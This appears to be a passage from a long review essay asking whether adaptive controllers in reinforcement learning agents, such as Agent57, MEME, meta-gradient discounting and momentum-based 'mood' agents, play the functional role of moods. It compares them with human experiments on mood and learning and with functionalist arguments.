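Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Mood Modelling within Reinforcement Learning*, built a mood into 70 simulated robots that wandered around a small arena. When two robots met, they played one round of a game, either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, in which each chose to cooperate or defect. In both games, each robot got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, and a robot that cooperated with a defector got nothing. A robot that defected against a cooperator got 5 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so defecting always scored more for the individual. It got only 2 in the Stag Hunt, so cooperating was the better reply to a cooperator.

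Each robot learned with Sarsa, an algorithm that updates the value of an action from the reward and the estimated value of the next action. The discount factor stayed at 0.95 and the learning rate at 0.1. Mood, a number from 0 to 100, determined how many of the last 20 payoffs the robot averaged to predict the future. At a mood of 25, the robot averaged 75% of them, and in better moods it averaged fewer. Mood also changed exploration by making a robot more likely to switch actions if it had chosen to defect in a good mood (above 70) or to cooperate in a bad mood (below 30).

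The formula for mood seems to compare each payoff with the robot's average so far. But it then adds a second term, meant to capture fairness, that contains the same average with the opposite sign. The two cancel, which leaves

change in mood = payoff − a × (gap between the two robots' average payoffs)

where a is 0.5 at a mood of 50 and falls as mood improves. Two robots with equal averages that defect against each other forever gain 1 point of mood per game, so 21 games take them from a neutral 50 into a good mood. This mood tracks payoffs and inequality, and has no record of whether outcomes beat expectations.

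Collenette and colleagues varied how strongly mood affected exploration and ran each version until behaviour settled. The figures show the share of games that ended in mutual cooperation.

| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma, anonymous opponents | Prisoner's Dilemma, known opponents | Stag Hunt, anonymous opponents | Stag Hunt, known opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Sarsa | 1.7% | 21.1% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
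| Memory, no effect on exploration | 8.4% | 21.1% | 11.4% | 21.6% |
| Mood effect of 0.4 | 29.7% | 32.1% | 31.3% | 33.8% |
| Mood effect of 0.8 | 78.9% | 63.2% | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Effect that varies with mood | 36.6% | 36.1% | 63.4% | 37.6% |

Against anonymous opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shares imply that the average payoff rises from about 1.4 points per game with ordinary Sarsa to about 2.9 with the strongest mood effect, close to the 3 points of full cooperation. Letting robots see an opponent's mood as well as its identity made almost no further difference.

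It is less clear that the robots learned to cooperate because they had moods. The robots have only two actions, so one that explores after choosing to defect must cooperate. A strong mood effect therefore overrides most of a happy robot's defections, and robots become happy even when they all defect. Against known opponents, the version with memory and no effect on exploration did no better than ordinary Sarsa, so in that condition the whole gain came from the override. The experiments did not include a robot with no mood that turns a fixed share of its defections into cooperation, which might have done as well.

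The design does combine a signal with settings, since one slowly changing number controls both memory and exploration. But the experiment measured final behaviour and did not test learning speed.

### Momentum in actor-critic agents

Chelu and Precup (2025) test learning speed more directly in *Mood as an Extrapolation Engine for Adaptive Learning & Decision-Making*, a poster at the neuroscience conference COSYNE. They use actor-critic agents, in which the actor holds the policy and the critic estimates values. They treat mood as momentum and add it to policy mirror descent, a family of methods in which each update favours higher-value actions but penalizes large departures from the current policy.

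In Chelu and Precup's theoretical analysis, momentum reduces the number of updates needed to reach the best policy. In their numerical experiments, it also made learning more efficient, especially in environments with few connections between states and long horizons. The robot's corridor is one such environment, because there is only one way along it and the 10-point station is thirty steps from the junction. An agent in such an environment has to make many small changes in a consistent direction, and momentum adds them up. Because momentum can amplify mistakes as easily as correct steps, Chelu and Precup also tested agents whose critics made errors, and found that the benefit persisted up to a certain level of error.

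The published abstract contains no figures, so the size of the speed-up and the level of error at which it disappears are unclear. Momentum is also an obvious explanation for the results that doesn't involve mood, since engineers have used it for decades to speed up many kinds of optimization, including the training of networks that have nothing to do with rewards. If Chelu and Precup used the usual kind, with a separate total for each part of the policy, then good results at one junction would mainly affect choices at that junction. Their agent would learn faster but would lack the breadth of a mood. Bennett and colleagues use a single number, which has that breadth but is less accurate.

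### Letting an agent discover its own bias

All these designers decided in advance what mood should do. In *Mood-Inspired Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation in Non-stationary Environments with Temporal Autocorrelation*, a project at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Streicher and Dayan propose to let an agent work this out for itself. The institute's undated project description gives no results for the main experiment.

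The agent faces a bandit problem in which a hidden factor affects the quality of all the options and changes gradually, so good periods tend to last a while. The agent has to infer from its rewards whether times are good or bad, much as a foraging animal might infer the season from the fruit it finds.

Streicher and Dayan first calculate, as a standard for comparison, how an ideal agent would behave if it knew how the hidden factor changes but could not see its current value. They then train an agent that starts without that knowledge and uses meta-gradients, the method that Xu and colleagues applied to the discount factor, to improve how it learns. They report having already used meta-gradients successfully to tune exploration in a bandit problem whose payoffs stayed the same.

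The agent is meant to learn a subjective reward function, a rule for how much each reward should count given what has happened recently. The bonus f × m in the momentum account is one such rule. A simple agent could learn f by the same kind of test that adjusts a learning rate. Suppose the mood is 2 and α is 0.5, so that raising f slightly would have raised the new estimate by the same amount. If the next reward from that option is 1.5 points above the new estimate, a higher f would have reduced the error, so with a meta-step of 0.01, f rises by 0.03. It falls by 0.03 if the reward is 1.5 points below. Over many choices, f should rise if good surprises tend to precede further improvement, and probably wouldn't otherwise.

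In this arrangement the mood is still a signal, but f is a setting that a controller adjusts. If the agent ends up with a bonus that resembles a running average of surprises, that would support Eldar and colleagues' claim that mood is a good solution to this kind of problem. If it approaches ideal behaviour with a quite different rule, such as exploring more whenever its rewards drop, that would weaken their account somewhat. Even a close match would be evidence only about what a mood is useful for, because the human brain might have arrived at the same rule for other reasons or might use a different one.

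## Do these controllers behave as moods do?

A mood is supposed to reflect how well things have been going and change how an agent learns. A running average of surprises does the first, and a discount factor or learning rate does the second. To play the role of a mood, a state should affect many things (breadth), outlast its causes but still come and go (duration), and depend on how well things have been going (cause). It should also shift several settings together (coordination), affect matters unrelated to its causes (carry-over), and change later experience in ways that change the state again (feedback).

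The table rates seven systems on these conditions. A setting counts as broad if it affects every situation in the agent's task. "Untested" means the published design does not determine the answer and its designers ran no experiment that would. The last row covers the agent in which mood adds a bonus to each reward. Eldar and colleagues proposed this agent as a theory, so its ratings come from its equations.

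| System | Breadth | Duration | Cause | Coordination | Carry-over | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDBD | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Meta-gradient discount | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Untested | Untested | Met |
| Agent57 | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Untested | Met |
| MEME | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Untested | Partly met |
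| Soft actor-critic's temperature | Met | Met | Not met | Not met | Untested | Met |
| Schweighofer and Doya's algorithm | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Untested | Met |
| Momentum mood | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Met | Met |

The momentum agent meets the most conditions, but through its mood signal; its learning rate and the strength of its mood bias stay fixed. None of the six systems that adjust a setting clearly meets the condition on cause, and none has shown carry-over.

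### Breadth, duration and feedback

IDBD fails on breadth because each of its learning rates belongs to a single weight. The average of all the rates doesn't supply that breadth, even though it would rise if the whole environment became less stable, because the algorithm never computes or uses it. The average only summarizes many separate adjustments and causes none of them.

IDBD's learning rates resemble moods well in duration. They build up over many errors, and they followed the best rate up and down when researchers kept changing how fast the target drifted. Soft actor-critic's temperature rises while the agent's choices are too predictable and falls once they become too random. Schweighofer and Doya reported that their algorithm readjusted its settings when the environment changed. The meta-gradient discount also persists, but its main trial used Atari games whose rules stay the same,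 so there was no temporary change for it to recover from.

Agent57 is a harder case because its bandit's preference lasts about as long as a mood might, but the settings that affect behaviour change much more often. The bandit keeps scores for many episodes, while an actor keeps a pair of settings for only one episode and then picks again, at random half the time. Even if the bandit always favoured the same one of the 32 policies, the actor would play that policy for only about two episodes in a row on average.

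Most of the systems meet the feedback condition, since a setting changes what the agent does or learns, which changes the evidence the controller receives. IDBD gets partial credit because its tests used predictors, which don't affect what they observe. Its rates still change later errors, which then change the rates. MEME gets partial credit because its shared training weakens the bandit's influence on which policies improve.

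### Why a schedule is not a mood

Suppose an engineer lowers the delivery robot's temperature linearly from 1 to 0.1 over 1,000 episodes. Like a mood, the temperature affects every choice and changes slowly, and the engineer could coordinate it with the learning rate by lowering both on the same timetable. But it doesn't respond to what happens to the robot. Halfway through, it is 0.55 whether the robot has reached the 10-point station 500 times or never. This is more like ageing than a mood, as if a person became steadily more cautious between the ages of 20 and 60 regardless of what happened to her.

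A graph of a setting over time may not show whether the setting followed a schedule or a controller that responds to events. Schaul and colleagues' bandit sometimes reduced randomness over training, much as a hand-designed schedule does. A researcher could tell the two apart by recording the controller's settings during one run and replaying them to a second agent as a fixed schedule. If she then cut the rewards halfway through a new run of each agent, the schedule would continue as before, while the settings of a controller that responds to rewards would diverge from it.

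### Good news, bad news and the discount factor

The meta-gradient discount seems at first to respond to good and bad news as a mood might. When the robot has raised its estimate for a square because the next one looks valuable, γ goes up if that next square proves valuable and down if it doesn't. The robot therefore looks further ahead after a pleasant surprise than after a disappointment.

With penalties, the pattern reverses. Suppose the robot's estimate for a square is 0 and the next square is worth −10. With γ at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls to −0.9. If later experience shows that the first square is worth −10, which is worse than expected, γ goes up. If it shows that there was no danger, γ goes down. γ multiplies the value of the next square, so a higher γ helps whenever the estimate was too close to zero, whether positive or negative.

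The discount therefore depends on outcomes, but good outcomes can raise or lower it, depending on whether the task involves gains or losses. A mood would not normally improve with one kind of good news and worsen with another, so the discount only partly meets the condition on cause.

None of the other systems meets this condition. Schweighofer and Doya's algorithm comes closest, since it compares recent reward with long-term reward, but whether a bad stretch raises or lowers each setting depends on random noise. Agent57 and MEME rank their policies by score, so a general fall in scores has no lasting effect on the ranking. IDBD responds to whether successive errors have the same sign, and soft actor-critic responds to the randomness of the agent's own choices.

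### Settings that shift together

Agent57's curiosity and horizon shift together only because Badia and colleagues paired them in advance. This shouldn't rule out a mood in Agent57, because a state's functional role depends on what the state does, not on who or what set it up. People also don't choose which aspects of their minds a mood changes, and if evolution fixed those connections, they were set in advance too.

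Better reasons to give Agent57 only partial credit are that its controller changes just two settings and that even these don't always move together. Agent57's first eight policies differ mainly in their horizons, and so do MEME's first five. By Kapturowski and colleagues' formulas, MEME's horizon shrinks from about 3,300 steps to about 980 across those five, while curiosity never exceeds about 3% of its maximum. A controller that moved among these policies would change how far ahead the agent looks and almost nothing else.

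In Schweighofer and Doya's algorithm, the same comparison of recent and long-term reward scales the change in all three settings. They all tend to move a lot when reward is far from its usual level and hardly at all when it is close. But each setting has its own random noise, so the directions of change are not coordinated. The inverse temperature may rise while the discount falls during one unusual stretch, and the opposite may happen during the next.

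The meta-gradient agent that adapts both γ and λ computes a separate derivative for each. The two might still move together if the same changes in the task favour adjusting both, which a researcher could check by plotting them over many runs. Soft actor-critic's controller changes one coefficient, and the momentum agent's mood changes only how large rewards seem, so neither has several settings to coordinate.

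### Which part of Agent57 would have the mood?

A person has one mood at a time, or at most a mixture, but Agent57 has 256 actors, each with its own bandit and current policy. Its central learner follows no policy of its own.

Even if all the actors' bandits came to favour the most patient policy, each actor would still pick a policy at random half the time. At any moment, about 132 actors would be playing the most patient policy and about four would be playing each of the other 31, so nearly half the actors would be playing other policies.

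We could attribute a mood to each of the 256 actors, since each has settings that affect everything it does during an episode. But these would be separate moods in actors that learn together: they use copies of the same network, so one actor's experience affects what all the others learn, while its bandit affects only its own choices. We could also attribute a single mood to the whole system, based on which policies are most common. That is more like the mood of a crowd, which describes many individuals and need not be a state of any one of them.

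MEME's central bandit makes the second option more plausible, because all the actors contribute scores to one record, and that record guides all their choices. But the actors don't all use the same settings at once. MEME's 64 actors play two games each, and if the bandit picks at random half the time, as its listed hyperparameters suggest, only about 68 of the 128 games would follow the favoured policy. The best candidate for a shared mood is therefore the bandit's set of preferences, which lasts for hundreds of episodes and influences every actor.

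MEME also has five evaluators, which measure performance and always follow the policy the bandit currently rates highest. They behave as a unit and have the most uniform settings in the system, but their scores don't go back to the bandit, so they have no influence on how those settings change.

### After the controller stops

Most of these controllers, including soft actor-critic's, work only during training. The meta-gradient discount has no effect once the weights are fixed, because there are no more updates. Agent57's evaluator can keep using its bandit, but once the bandit has settled on a policy, the agent's curiosity and horizon stay the same from one episode to the next.

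An agent with constant settings may still be cautious or adventurous, much as a person can be by temperament. Its training history explains its character, but a new run of failures doesn't change it. If only the controller produced mood-like changes, the deployed agent would have none, even if the agent had moods during training.

*Parameters as Trait Indicators* makes a similar distinction in people. It treats the strength of a person's mood bias, written f, as a sign of how stable her moods generally are. On this view, f is part of her temperament, while her mood rises and falls. The momentum agent also has a fixed f and a changing mood. Its mood affects its choices only by changing how it learns, so if an engineer froze its value estimates, the agent could still compute a mood, but that mood would no longer affect its choices.

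But estimates of a person's learning settings do vary somewhat. In an exploratory analysis, *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* compared people's current feelings with the learning rates that best fitted their choices. In a bandit task, stress was associated with more sensitivity to losses and happiness with less. The researchers found no such relationship in a second task, where the better option changed over time. If the first result holds up, people's learning rates have a lasting part and a part that varies with mood, whereas an agent whose controller has stopped has only the lasting part.

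### A wheel of fortune

Carry-over is the hardest condition to check, because an experimenter must change one thing without directly changing a second, unrelated one. Eldar and Niv (2015) did this with slot machines and a wheel of fortune in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*.

Their 56 participants played three games, each with three new slot machines. A machine paid 25 cents or nothing, with a fixed chance of 20%, 40% or 60%, and participants had 42 choices per game to learn which machines were best. Between the first and second games, they watched a wheel spin for 42 seconds. The researchers had rigged it so that half the participants won $7 and half lost $7, and the losses came out of their real earnings.

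The draw affected how people felt but had no effect on the machines. On a scale from −5 to 5, average mood rose by 0.38 after a win and fell by 0.97 after a loss. By the third game, the difference between winners and losers was no longer statistically significant, so the effect lasted perhaps ten or twenty minutes.

At the end, participants chose between machines from different games without seeing the outcomes, so they had to rely on what they had learned. The most important choices were between two machines with the same chance of paying, one from before the draw and one from after. Participants whose questionnaire answers indicated unstable moods tended to prefer the machine from after the draw if they had won it, and the one from before if they had lost. Participants with more stable moods showed no such bias.

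The same pattern appeared in 30 people tested in an ordinary laboratory and in 26 tested in a brain scanner, but it only just reached the usual threshold for significance in each group (p = 0.05). The scans provide some further support, because in people with less stable moods, a brain area that responds to rewards reacted more strongly to slot-machine wins after a win on the wheel and more weakly after a loss.

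The draw did not bias participants' estimates of how often each machine paid, so it seems to have changed how good each reward felt. The preference also remained when Eldar and Niv accounted for changes in exploration, which they measured by estimating an inverse temperature for each game. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that people carry a mood from one situation to another by changing an exploration setting.

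In the model that best explained the choices of people with unstable moods, mood changes the perceived size of each reward:

perceived reward = reward × fᵐ

Here m is the mood, from −1 to 1, and f is the strength of the bias. If f is 1, mood has no effect. About a quarter of the participants had an f above 1.3. With an f of 1.3, a 25-cent reward would feel like 32.5 cents in the best possible mood and about 19 cents in the worst.

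Eldar and Niv acknowledge that mood may not cause the effect. A win on the wheel might improve mood and separately make later rewards feel larger. They also consider whether each extra 25 cents might be worth more to people who have just gained $7. They think this unlikely, because economists usually find the opposite and it wouldn't explain why only people with unstable moods showed the effect.

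### How reliable is carry-over in people?

Later experiments with the same kind of draw found related effects, but not always the same ones. In *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* (Michely, Eldar and colleagues, 2020), 64 volunteers learned which images were most likely to bring a small reward. Each volunteer won £7 to £9 in the draw in one session and lost a similar amount in another. Overall, they preferred images they had learned about in a better mood. But half of them were taking an antidepressant, which strengthened the preference after a win, so the overall result may overstate the effect in unmedicated people.

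In *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, Pulcu, Guinea and colleagues (2024) tested 45 people in one study and 74 in another. Winning or losing a draw changed people's moods but had no significant effect on how well they then learned about abstract shapes. In a preference test at least 24 hours later, they gave more weight to shapes they had learned about after a win than after a loss, an effect the experiment would have missed if it had measured only performance during learning.

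*What is in the feedback?* found even less. People put in a sad mood before a learning task performed no worse than those put in a happy or neutral mood.

In Eldar and Niv's modelling, outcomes changed the moods of people with stable moods too, but those moods didn't noticeably change how they valued rewards. An agent with no carry-over in its learned values could likewise have a mood that doesn't affect how it values rewards. Finding carry-over would therefore be more informative than not finding it, especially if an experiment measured only one possible effect of mood.

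The existing trials of artificial agents can't provide either result. Badia and colleagues trained Agent57 separately on each Atari game, so no agent went from a good run at *Pong* to a game of *Skiing*. Kapturowski and colleagues did the same with MEME and suggest training one set of weights on all the games as future work. The meta-gradient trial also used a separate agent for each game. Success on 57 games shows that the same design works for many games, but not that one agent carries anything from one game to another.

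### A two-task test for agents

A researcher could adapt the wheel-of-fortune experiment by giving one agent two unrelated jobs. Our robot, for example, could alternate between delivering in the corridor and sorting parcels in a depot. The jobs would share no squares, actions or rewards, but one controller would adjust the robot's settings in both.

Once the settings have levelled off, the researcher raises the reward for deliveries in a third of the runs, lowers it in another third and leaves it alone in the rest. The reward for sorting never changes. While the robot sorts, she records its choices and the settings in use. She occasionally has it choose between sorting options without showing it the outcomes, as in the final slot-machine game.

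She runs three versions of the experiment. In the free version, the controller works normally. In the clamped version, she holds the settings at their old values whenever the robot is sorting. In the reset version, the controller can adjust the settings during sorting, but each time the robot switches from deliveries to sorting, she restores the settings and the controller's memory to what they were before the reward changed.

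These versions are necessary because both jobs may use the same neural network. If they do, learning about deliveries could change the shared weights, and therefore how the robot sorts, even if the controller did nothing. The table shows how to interpret a change in sorting choices relative to runs in which the reward for deliveries stayed the same.

| Free | Clamped | Reset | Most likely explanation |
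|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | No change | There is no carry-over, or it is too small to detect |
| Change | No change | No change | The controller carries the effect from deliveries to sorting |
| Change | Change | Change | Shared weights carry the effect |
| Change | No change | Change | Shared weights have a small effect, and the controller amplifies it during sorting |

The second row would be the best evidence of mood-like carry-over. If the settings changed during sorting but the choices did not, the researcher should run the experiment for longer, since a new discount factor takes time to affect choices.

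The direction of the change also matters. If raising and lowering the reward for deliveries both made the robot explore more while sorting, the controller would be responding to the change itself and not to whether it was an improvement.

### What the seven systems would probably do

The momentum agent's equations give a definite prediction. Suppose delivery and sorting both pay 5 points, and the robot expects 5 from each. Delivery pay then rises to 10, and the robot alternates between one delivery and one round of sorting. The learning rate and the speed of the mood are both 0.5, and the mood's full value counts as a bonus.

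| Round of sorting | Estimate afterwards, mood free | Estimate afterwards, mood clamped or reset to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 3 | 6.02 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.41 | 5 |
| 5 | 5.14 | 5 |

The robot overvalues sorting for a few rounds, although the job's reward has not changed. After the second round, it would choose sorting over another job that it correctly valued at 6 points. After the fifth round, the effect would be almost gone, so a researcher who tested only then would probably miss it.

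IDBD should show no carry-over if the two jobs use separate inputs, because the learning rates for one job's inputs don't affect those for the other's. A meta-gradient discount shared by both jobs could produce slow carry-over. If larger rewards for distant deliveries raised γ, the robot would also begin to relearn its sorting estimates with a longer horizon.

Schweighofer and Doya's algorithm might produce an effect that averages out across runs. A higher reward for deliveries would lift recent reward above its long-term level, but whether the inverse temperature rose or fell would depend on random noise. The robot's sorting would become less random in some runs and more random in others, so the researcher would have to compare the spread of the results as well as their average.

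A bandit like Agent57's could have a similar problem if it pooled the scores from both jobs. When the reward for deliveries rises, the policies that the robot happened to use on more deliveries would score higher, and the bandit would then favour them for sorting too. This would be carry-over, but the favoured policies could vary from run to run.

Soft actor-critic could produce a more regular effect if it used one temperature for both delivery and sorting. Suppose each job has two options, the robot picks the worse one 10% of the time, and the controller keeps average entropy at that level. A higher reward for the better delivery option then doubles the gap in estimated value between the two delivery options. The robot's delivery choices become more predictable, so the controller raises the temperature until average entropy returns to its target. If the robot makes equally many choices in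 each job and its other estimates stay the same, it will now pick the worse sorting option about 18% of the time.

A change in delivery pay could therefore make the robot choose more randomly when sorting, and clamping the temperature would prevent this. The researcher could make two other changes to test whether the effect resembles a response to good news. A larger penalty for the worse delivery option would widen the gap between the options and increase randomness in the same way, even though nothing had improved. Paying equally more for both options would make deliveries more rewarding but leave the gap and the temperature unchanged. The momentum agent's mood, by contrast, would respond to the extra pay and raise its estimate for sorting.

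## Does a shared computational description make a setting a mood?

If a robot's controller passed the two-task test, the researcher might make any of three claims, each stronger than the last: that the same equations describe the robot's setting and a person's mood, that the setting plays the same role in the robot as a mood does in a person, or that the robot is in a mood. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one.

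### Why a shared equation is not a shared role

Coffee at 80 degrees in a room at 20 degrees might lose a tenth of the difference every minute, cooling to 74 and then 68.6. If a robot with a learning rate of 0.1 expects 8 points from a station that now gives 2, it lowers its estimate to 7.4 and then 6.86. Both follow the same equation, in which a quantity closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step. But the coffee isn't estimating the temperature of the room, and its temperature doesn't guide any choice.

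In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it takes, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry them out. For example, a cash register adds prices because their sum is what the customer owes. It may add digits from the right and carry, and it may use gears or a chip.

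A learning-rate controller has the same three levels. It computes how much weight to give new evidence so that the agent's estimates stay accurate in a changing world. IDBD and a Kalman filter do this with different algorithms, and either could run on many kinds of hardware. The coffee shares an equation with the robot but has no description at Marr's computational level, because its temperature serves no purpose.

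Two systems can even match at the computational level but differ in functional role. Suppose two robots each keep a running average of their prediction errors to detect whether conditions are improving. One adds this average to its rewards, so a good run of deliveries also raises its estimate of the value of sorting. The other displays it on a screen in the engineer's office. The averages have the same causes, but only the first affects what its robot learns. Marr's levels explain how a process does its job, while a functional role also includes what the rest of the system does with the result.

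Two quantities can also play the same role without sharing an equation. Eldar and colleagues compute mood from prediction errors, whereas Bennett and colleagues compute it from advantages, yet either number could affect an agent's later learning in much the same way.

### An argument for artificial moods

Someone who accepts all this could still argue that some agents have moods:

1. A mood is whatever state plays the mood role.
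2. The mood role is to adjust learning and choice slowly, broadly and in response to what has happened.
3. Some controllers make adjustments of this kind.
4. So agents with these controllers have moods.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) make a similar inference about emotions in their survey of the field, *Artificial Emotion*. One of their examples is EMA, a model that continually re-evaluates its progress, threats and mismatches between expectations and outcomes, and uses the resulting emotional states to decide whether to keep, adjust or abandon a goal. They consider such systems compelling evidence that designers can build AI that has emotional states rather than merely recognising or imitating them.

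The argument about moods also relies on an unstated assumption, that the controller is part of the agent.

### Does a mood need a feeling or a body?

According to role functionalism, a mood is whatever plays the mood role, regardless of what it is made of. Another kind of functionalist identifies mood with the particular state that plays the role in humans, which might be a setting of the brain's neuromodulators. On this second view, a robot could have something that works like a mood without having a mood.

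People who think that moods are essentially felt will reject both versions. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a classic definition by the psychiatrist Jean Delay, in which mood gives every state of mind "a pleasant or unpleasant tone". If that tone has to be experienced, having the right causes and effects is not enough to make a state a mood unless they guarantee experience.

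Some scientists define emotion and mood without reference to feeling. Erdman and Eldar call a feeling the conscious perception of an emotion, which implies that emotions can occur outside awareness. They define a mood as a lasting emotional state, so by their definitions a mood could presumably go unfelt too. Van Dooren, de Kleijn and colleagues (2021), in *The exploration-exploitation trade-off in a foraging task*, think the experience of a mood probably doesn't affect how people control their behaviour, although the brain chemistry underlying it does. A functionalist can take this as a sign that feeling is no part of a mood's role, but a critic can reply that the role therefore leaves out what matters most about a mood.

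Li and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining artificial emotion as the technical integration of emotional states into an AI's representations and decisions. They say this does not imply that the AI feels anything as a human does, and they compare the term to "artificial neural network", which borrows an idea from the brain. Under this definition, an artificial mood is easy to build but does not have to be a mood, just as an artificial neuron does not have to be a nerve cell.

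Other theories make the body essential. Clark and colleagues, for example, tie mood to how well a person expects to predict her own bodily state. Agent57 has no bodily signals to predict, so on this account it has nothing for a mood to be about. A robot with a battery is a less clear case. Li and colleagues describe iCub robots that become more cautious and do less as their power runs down, and call this "anxiety-like". A low battery is a condition of the robot's own body that affects what it can do, but the resulting behaviour may be closer to tiredness than to anxiety.

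### Does mood change people's learning settings?

The argument also assumes that moods adjust learning and choice. If human moods don't change learning rates, exploration or discounting, a controller that changes those settings isn't doing what a mood does.

Van Dooren and colleagues tested exploration with a game in which 117 people had five minutes to collect berries hidden in nine bushes. They could search the landscape for new bushes or zoom in on one and pick from it. In theory, a forager should leave a bush when the rate of picking there falls to the average rate for the whole landscape, including travel time. The researchers counted leaving earlier than this as exploration and staying longer as exploitation. Between two rounds of the game, participants spent ten minutes listening to music and writing about an exciting or a sad event.

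People whose arousal rose between the rounds tended to explore more, while people whose mood became more pleasant tended to exploit more. The researchers had expected good moods to increase exploration, as Herz and colleagues' theory also suggests. An excited mood combines higher arousal with greater pleasantness, which were linked to opposite behaviours in this experiment.

The finding is statistically significant but not very firm. Changes in arousal and pleasantness explained only about 9% of the variation in how people changed their foraging, and the mood ratings themselves at a given time did not reliably predict foraging. Few people in the sad condition became very sad, since only 14 of the 60 gave relatively low ratings. Leaving a bush early also needn't mean that an exploration setting has changed. As van Dooren and colleagues point out, a person would also leave early if she overestimated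 the landscape's average yield or underestimated the current bush's.

*What is in the feedback?* measured the settings more directly. Forty-five people relived a happy, neutral or sad memory several times while they learned which of two keys went with each of six pictures. The researchers fitted a learning rate and a measure of random choice to each person's responses, and neither differed significantly between the three groups. They had found a higher learning rate in happy people in an earlier experiment with nearly the same procedure. They suggest the results differed because the happy participants in the earlier experiment were also more aroused. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing both results, and with 14 to 17 people per group they could easily have missed a modest effect.

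In *Prefrontal cortex stimulation normalizes deficient adaptive learning from outcome contingencies*, Sarrazin, Overman and colleagues (2024) compared 43 people with depressive symptoms with 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants chose between two shapes. A 10p win was assigned to one shape and a 10p loss to either the same shape or the other. In some blocks the losses followed a pattern that occasionally reversed, so each loss was informative, while in others they fell at random. A good learner should have a higher learning rate for losses when they are informative. People with depressive symptoms adjusted this rate less than healthy people did.

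If this result is right, low mood affects the controller of the learning rate more than the rate itself. The closest counterpart in IDBD would be a smaller meta-step, the constant that determines how quickly learning rates change. But the researchers did not preregister this comparison, and they took the healthy participants from an earlier study. The difference also appeared in a model that kept each person's choice randomness constant throughout the task, but not in one that let it vary from block to block. Electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex during the task increased the adjustment in people with low mood, but that is evidence about the effect of stimulation, not of mood.

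Findings in patients differ on which setting changes. *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states* describes a meta-analysis that linked weaker sensitivity to reward to depression with a loss of pleasure. A broader meta-analysis of mood and anxiety disorders found no reliable difference in sensitivity, but found that patients learned faster from punishments and more slowly from rewards.

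The evidence on discounting is no clearer. According to the review of earlier work in *Gender differences in the effects of emotion induction on intertemporal decision-making*, both positive and negative emotions can make people either more or less patient. Gratitude and nostalgia have made people more patient in some experiments, while extroverts in a good mood have more strongly preferred immediate rewards. *Adapting temporal preference to scarcity* found that people who reported more fear, sadness and anger over the past day discounted delayed rewards more steeply. But the study measured emotions and discounting at the same time, so hardship could have caused both. The meta-analysis *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) found no effect of acute stress, though stress isn't the same as mood.

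In these experiments, people usually choose between, say, €20 now and €40 in a month. Their choice depends on how much they discount future rewards, but also on whether they need money now and trust the experimenter, so it doesn't directly measure the discount used in their brain's learning, if there is one.

There is better evidence that mood changes how large a reward seems, including the work on depressed moods that Eldar and colleagues cite. In the model that best fitted people's choices in Michely and colleagues' experiment, winning or losing the draw also changed the subjective value of later rewards. Even this effect is hard to measure in an individual. Carrillo and colleagues simulated mood ratings with known parameters and then tried to recover the parameters from the ratings. They recovered baseline mood and the weight of past feedback well. For the effect of mood on how people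 perceive feedback, the correlation between true and recovered values was below 0.4 once the ratings contained realistic noise. Experiments that also record choices, as Michely and colleagues' did, provide more information for estimating the parameters.

The evidence doesn't justify including changes in learning rate, exploration or discounting in the definition of a mood. Moods may well affect these settings in some circumstances, but nobody has shown that they do so reliably, or in which direction.

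### Thermostats and optimisers

The argument's description of what a mood does is also very easy to satisfy. Engineers often train image classifiers with a rule that cuts the learning rate to a tenth whenever the error has stopped improving for several rounds. This rule acts slowly, affects every weight in the network and responds to how well training has been going. A heating system that sets its boiler by the average temperature of the past few days also acts slowly, affects the whole house and responds to past conditions. It doesn't learn, but another model could gradually learn the household's routine. If these systems fit the description, it probably leaves something out.

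A defender of artificial moods can reply by defining the role of a mood more narrowly, for example with the six conditions used earlier. The rule for the classifier only lowers the learning rate, so it can't recover as a mood does. The heating system responds to temperature and has no effect on unrelated matters. *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States* (Trimmer, Paul and colleagues, 2013) suggests another refinement, which is to treat moods as changing dispositions to make positive and negative evaluations. An animal that hears a rustle in the grass must decide whether to approach possible food or withdraw from a possible predator. In a low mood, it would presumably need less evidence to withdraw. A boiler controller doesn't evaluate anything in this way.

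The finer role excludes thermostats, but it also casts doubt on the claim that some controllers play the role. None of the six setting-changing systems compared earlier clearly depended on how well things had been going, and none had shown carry-over. The argument works only if the controllers play the same role that defines a mood, and at present the coarse role is the only one they clearly play.

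A role can also be described in too much detail. If the role of a mood included snapping at colleagues, dogs couldn't have moods. The philosopher Ned Block described this as a general problem for functionalism. A loose description of the role attributes minds to systems that lack them, which he called liberalism, while a strict one denies minds to creatures that have them, which he called chauvinism. There is no agreed way to choose the right level of detail for moods.

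Broekens, in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, raises the same difficulty from the designer's side by asking why a particular signal should be called an emotion or mood. His example is a sense of control, which could be calculated in two ways. One formula compares the value of the agent's present situation with the value of the next one, which indicates how completely the agent has learned its surroundings. The other compares the best and worst situations it could reach next, which indicates how much choice it has. In a familiar corridor with only one way forward, the first formula gives a high sense of control because the agent has learned its surroundings, while the second gives a low one because the agent has no choice. Broekens considers the two formulas equally plausible.

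Broekens finds joy just as difficult. Prediction errors are associated with dopamine activity, which is associated with euphoria. People enjoy a joke less each time they hear it, and prediction errors shrink as an outcome becomes familiar. He asks whether these similarities mean that joy *is* the prediction error. They make that a reasonable hypothesis, but a signal could share all of them and still lack other features of joy.

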